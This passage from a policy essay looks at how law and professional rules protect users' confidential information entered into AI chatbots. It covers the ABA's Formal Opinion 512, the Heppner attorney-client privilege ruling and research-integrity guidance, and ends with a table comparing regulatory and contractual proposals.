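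Courts in the United States may refuse to enforce a sum set in a contract if it is far larger than any plausible loss. They are more willing to enforce it when the real loss would be hard to measure, as it would be for an unpublished discovery. A more practical objection is that individuals and small laboratories can't negotiate with a large provider. Universities already buy journal subscriptions in groups, and they could buy AI services the same way, with one auditor working for all of them.

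### What lawyers and researchers already owe others

Professional rules put duties on the user. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer should also understand the tool's terms and privacy policy, which is difficult, since even the Stanford team had trouble with them. The opinion is guidance, and each state decides what its own lawyers must do.

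A February 2026 ruling shows that permission to train can hurt users even if the provider never trains on their conversations. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of fraud, had used Claude to work on his defence and then sent the results to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect these documents from prosecutors. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect his conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, including the authorities. The judge suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

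The ruling concerns legal privilege, which has its own tests, so it doesn't decide whether a scientist loses trade secret protection by sharing the secret in a chat. But a provider accused of taking a trade secret would probably make a similar argument based on the same terms.

Researchers have a duty to protect one another's unpublished work. Guidance on the MIT mathematics department's website tells readers not to upload non-public material without its owner's permission and to check the provider's data settings first. The US National Institutes of Health forbids its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications. The chemist's notes include her student's unpublished work, so she should have asked the student before pasting them into a chatbot.

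These rules discipline lawyers, who have the least information about how providers use conversations. They may still help indirectly, because a law firm that can't use consumer accounts will pay for a business contract, and providers that want law firms as customers will have to offer better terms.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Route covered | Who can check it | Status in December 2026 |
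|---|---|---|---|
| Thom's disclosure list | Mainly training on text or derived material | The user in part; an inspector for the rest | Proposed in September; no duty to comply |
| AGMAI's recommendations | Hints and human steering | Anyone who reads the release, but not whether it is complete | Voluntary; OpenAI followed them in part |
| EU summary of training content | Training, for all users together | The European Commission | In force |
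| California's AB 2013 | Training, for all users together | State authorities, with difficulty | In force; xAI is challenging it in court |
| French presumption of use | Use of copyrighted works, including training | A civil court | Passed by the Senate; not yet debated by the full Assembly |
| European Parliament's presumption | Use of copyrighted works, including training | A civil court | Non-binding resolution |
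| Presumption for confidential ideas | Training and direct access | A court-appointed expert | Precedents in patent and trade secret law; none specific to chats |
| Opt-in by default | Training on text and, if the rule says so, ratings | An inspector with test accounts | Not the default at the largest consumer chatbot providers |
| Separate research teams and models | Direct access and training | An auditor | No general rule for AI providers |
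| Duty of loyalty | All, in principle | A court | Academic proposal |
| Ban on competing with users | All, if the rule is broad enough | An independent holder of dated results | EU rule for some platforms; no general rule for chatbots |
| Contractual penalties and audits | Whatever the contract names | The customer's auditor | Open to customers who can negotiate |
| Professional duties | All, by limiting what users share | Bar associations, universities and funders | In force in some professions |
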